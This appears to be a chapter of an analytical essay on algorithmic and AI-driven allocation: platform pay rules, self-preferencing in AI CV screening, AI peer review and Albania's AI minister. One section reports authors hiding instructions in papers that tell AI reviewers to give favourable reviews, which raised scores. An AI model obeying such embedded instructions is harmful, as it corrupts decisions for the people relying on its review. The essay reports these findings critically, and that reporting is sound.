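The convention also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Bot Populi, in an analysis of the text, warns that companies could use this requirement to keep their formulas secret, and that pricing, rankings and job assignments may fall outside the right to a review. Employers also had objections. MacDonald and colleagues, lawyers writing for companies, report that negotiators fought hard over the rules on automated management, partly because some thought regulating technology was outside the ILO's role.

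### A view of the objective or a share in it

Most of these rights let workers see more of the formula without giving them a vote on its objective. The driver in Milan may learn that the system takes account of how often drivers accept trips, but the company still decides whether to maximize profit, shorten passengers' waits or give drivers a steady income. Bot Populi makes the same criticism of the ILO convention, which does not require platforms to reveal a system's objectives or to consult workers about its design.

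For employees, the directive goes further and requires a platform to consult their representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives. That help could reduce the disadvantage ordinary people face when they challenge a statistical model. But the representatives have no veto, so a company can listen to them and go ahead anyway, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. Drivers who are genuinely self-employed don't have this right to consultation.

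New York's rule has more effect on pay, because companies must pay drivers at least the minimum however their algorithms work. It is like requiring a Soviet planning computer to include at least some washing machines in its plan. Uber can still maximize its profit, but only within that limit. The commission, not the drivers, set the limit after hearing evidence from drivers' organizations and the companies.

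Collective bargaining could give drivers a more direct say in the pay formula, because they could refuse to work until the company agreed to change it. The directive requires governments to encourage bargaining but does not guarantee an agreement.

Better information can still help workers win such limits. The Oxford study began with individual requests for data, and Worker Info Exchange has used the results in its campaigns. In the United States, a similar project called FairFare collected drivers' records to estimate Uber's share of fares. It influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. Both projects needed an organization to combine the records, because one driver's records show little about how the company treats others.

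These conflicts are mainly about money and the power to set rules, and they show little sign of drivers competing for rank. Not all of them began with algorithms, since cities were regulating taxi fares long before Uber existed. But New York's lockouts are clear evidence that conflict over pay shifted to the data used to set it, because the companies had no reason to manipulate the utilization rate until the city made it part of the pay formula.

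## AI systems that allocate by judgment

A formula can use only the kinds of facts its designers included, so a shift-scheduling program may give a parent no way to report a sick child. A large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to read and write, can read the parent's message and weigh it against a colleague's. Employers now use such models to screen job applicants, and many researchers use them to review papers.

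Language models bring discretion back to allocation, so pleas can change the result again. This gives people a reason to spend time on pleas, which Milgrom wanted fixed rules to prevent.

AI systems that allocate by judgment also don't fully separate the rules for allocating from the information applicants supply. In Colombia, a family could lie about its housing, but no answer could change the weights in the poverty formula. A language model receives both its instructions and the applicant's documents as text, so a sentence in an application can sometimes work as an instruction.

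### CVs written by the model that screens them

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour their own writing. They had several models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Each model then judged whether its own summary or the human one was stronger.

Xu and colleagues measure bias as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other, so a bias of 82% means the model picks its own 91% of the time. After adjusting for measurable differences in the writing, they found biases of 67–82% in the five larger models. Three of these models also tended to pick their own summary when human judges had preferred the human-written one. The models did not reliably favour their own summaries over those of other models, and GPT-4o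 chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own.

In simulated hiring rounds, a model chose four of ten CVs for interviews. Five had summaries written by people, and the other five were the same CVs with summaries written by the model. Those with the model's summaries were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Real applicants probably gain less, because in the main experiment the models saw only the summaries and had to choose one. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with newer models and more realistic applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, a letter by the most favoured model raised a candidate's average score by 0.45 points, and one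 by the least favoured lowered it by 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

Small advantages can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used a small free model and the 25 weaker ones used one of the best models for writing. This pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates off the shortlist, in addition to the roughly two who lost their places even when everybody used the same model, partly because scores vary from one run to the next. The study had no human-written letters, so it measures the effect of choosing one AI tool over another.

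The evaluators gave the most credit to letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and any applicant can ask a model to write such a letter. If all applicants do so, the advantage cancels out, as with Frank's new suits. Employers also learn less from the letters. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of Freelancer.com which found that AI-written applications caused employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often, because a good application no longer showed that the applicant was capable.

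Older forms of bias have changed too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 14 models pairs of CVs that differed in the applicant's name. Only the oldest model, from 2023, favoured names typical of white Americans, by 2.12 percentage points. But disputes over earlier decisions continue. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The judge did not decide whether the algorithms had discriminated.

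### An objective written in sentences

Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' bias towards their own writing. In one test, they told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and to judge only its quality. In another, they combined the screening model's vote with those of two small models that showed little bias.

| Screening model | Original bias | With the added instruction | With a vote of three models |
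|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

An employer can therefore change who gets an interview by editing a few words. Anyone who cares about the outcome has a reason to fight over those words, as a Soviet minister would have fought over how much weight planners gave to tractors. But the instruction removed only about a quarter of GPT-4o's bias. The rest came from training, where nobody had written it down as an objective. Voting reduced the bias more, although small models may also be worse at judging a CV.

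The same model can also apply very different standards to different tasks. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 out of 10, including papers that human reviewers thought were poor. They then gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the final decisions. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). All 44 were among the 107, so GPT-4o picked good papers but applied a much stricter standard. A conference that asks a model to accept good papers therefore also lets the model set the threshold for acceptance.

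### Hidden messages to the reviewer

Places at leading conferences are scarce and bring researchers jobs and rank, so authors have strong reasons to influence reviewers. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 papers in a public archive with instructions, hidden from human readers, for any AI reviewer to be favourable. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

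One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not need to help the author. The 18 papers are probably an undercount, since authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly.

Lin cites an experiment in which hidden instructions raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Such instructions are purely influence activity, because they give the reviewer no information about the research. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models remain highly vulnerable to them while others are much more resistant. It also describes subtler methods, such as rewording a paper without changing its meaning.

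Individual reviewers have handed these decisions to AI at many conferences that never chose to do so. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. For papers whose reviewers were barred from using AI, detection software classed only 52.2% of reviews as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers whose reviewers were allowed to use it. The software makes mistakes, but some reviewers clearly used AI despite the ban.

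Some organizers prefer to use AI openly. Lin reports that the AAAI conference began giving each paper an AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review contains no score, so people still make the decision.

### Whether AI reviewers favour AI papers

The evidence on AI reviewers is weaker than the evidence on CVs. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to similar human-written ones. People then judged the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. People might agree with the AI reviewers more often on pairs with smaller gaps.

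Sharma and colleagues looked for the same bias in over 125,000 pairings of real papers and reviews. Most of what looked like favouritism at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, arose because AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and a larger share of AI-assisted papers were weak. Reviewers who used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, and scored other papers 0.25 points higher. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this 0.38-point difference shrank to 0.10 and was not quite statistically significant.

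Admitting to AI use may still lower a paper's marks. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty for disclosing that AI had helped with a paper, but every AI reviewer tested gave lower marks to papers that disclosed that AI had done all the work. Authors who rely entirely on AI therefore have a reason to hide it, just as the Georgian families had a reason to hide their livestock.

AI reviewers are also poor at picking out the top papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three recent models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR papers. Human scores distinguished papers given a talk from those given only a poster, but none of the models' scores did.

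### What Diella decides

Albania's AI minister, Diella, would be a much bolder test. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised more than a year ago that it would award every public tender, but there is still no public evidence that it has awarded one. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the state agency AKSHI first created Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

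In 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still described AI in procurement as a plan. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government announcement, gives autumn of the following year as the target. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October, gives the start as within the autumn. The announcement lists the aims as automation, lower costs, transparency and better public services, which is much less than letting AI choose the winners. It also describes an agreement under which UNOPS, a United Nations agency, is to give the state's central purchasing body six months of technical help.

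Prosecutors suspect AKSHI officials of rigging tenders unrelated to Diella. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, but the known facts of the case do not establish this.

Corruption would still be possible even if bribes did not affect the model's choices. Suppose a hospital needs ten ambulances, and an official wants a friend's company to win. The official could require delivery within nine days, knowing that only the friend has ambulances in stock. The model would then correctly choose the friend's bid. Other bidders would have reason to bribe the person who writes the requirements instead of the model's operators.

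### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

AI might also change who makes decisions in ordinary companies. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning could not work because the necessary knowledge was scattered among many people. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this objection because it can record local knowledge that people previously could not put into words or pass on, and because it lets headquarters process far more information.

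Suppose a shop manager's knowledge of local customers is worth 10 to the company, and coordinating all its shops from headquarters is worth 6. Without AI, headquarters lacks the local knowledge, so the company does better by letting the manager decide. If AI can record 70% of what the manager knows, a decision made at headquarters is worth 7 + 6 = 13, so the company does better by letting headquarters decide.

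Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They warn that economic centralization can lead to political centralization and reduce people's incentive to learn. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) had already raised the political danger, including the risk of corruption and even totalitarianism.

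The effect on learning could undo the gain. If the manager no longer decides anything and learns only half as much about local customers, headquarters gets 3.5 + 6 = 9.5, less than the original 10. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which reduced learning affects society as a whole. People who study a particular problem also add to general knowledge, so if AI discourages them from learning, that general knowledge could gradually disappear.

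Managers may also refuse to share what they know. A shop manager who expects AI to take over the job has a reason to keep poor records, as Soviet factory managers did. AI might detect some of this by comparing sales, deliveries and messages, but it cannot record what nobody has written down or said.

AI could also move decisions away from headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the argument, Goldfarb accepts that AI may centralize power but does not treat this as certain. A cheap model could give the shop manager the company-wide information that only headquarters used to have. In the example, a manager who captured more than half the value of coordination would do better than headquarters' 13. Whether the decision moves to headquarters or to the shop manager depends partly on who gets access to the records, which the company's present owners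 decide.

### The quarrel over a "handover"

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had said in an October lecture at Harvard that the industry had silently accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation that "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", even though they do not agree that it is good.

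Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

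Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one directly about allocation. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using criteria derived from human values. In a February 2026 interview about life-critical decisions, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

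Rival executives objected to the general idea of handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

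Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called automating such tasks "clearly desirable in many cases" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), but added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, for example to protect jobs.

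Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

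Amodei's and Altman's stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Both say people should keep control, and both run companies that sell increasingly autonomous AI. They were also competing for customers and public trust, and Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier.

Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car but much less so for allocation. Suppose a city asks a model to allocate 100 subsidized flats among 1,000 families. The model completes a task if its instructions are to put the families who have waited longest first, but it governs more as the instructions become vaguer. If it has to put the most deserving families first, it must weigh a sick child against ten years on the waiting list, which is the kind of question that elected councils argue about. An official could still describe either job as processing housing applications.

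### What carries over from formulas

People adapt to a language model much as they adapt to a formula, but secrecy protects the model less. A Colombian official had to learn the formula's weights before finding answers that worked. A job applicant can often ask the same commercial model the employer uses to score a draft letter, then revise it until the score stops rising, without seeing the employer's instructions.

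Manipulation may also be harder to spot. Colombia's false records clustered just below a published cut-off, and many were nearly identical. A model can write a different letter for each applicant, and a shortlist has no fixed passing score for suspicious cases to cluster around.

However, researchers can test a model by submitting the same CV thousands of times and changing only the name or the author of the summary, as Gao and Xu and their colleagues did. An official would soon notice the repetition. Such tests find patterns across many cases, but they may not explain why one person was rejected. With Robodebt, a single court case could expose the faulty arithmetic used in hundreds of thousands of debts. A model may give a different reason for each rejection, so applicants could find it harder to prove that they share a grievance.

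Most of these experiments measured scores, so they do not show whether applicants put more or less effort into competing than they did with human recruiters. The closest evidence is a study by Emma Wiles and John Horton, which Pagan and colleagues cite. When both employers and job seekers had generative AI, people sent more applications, but the matching of workers to jobs did not improve.
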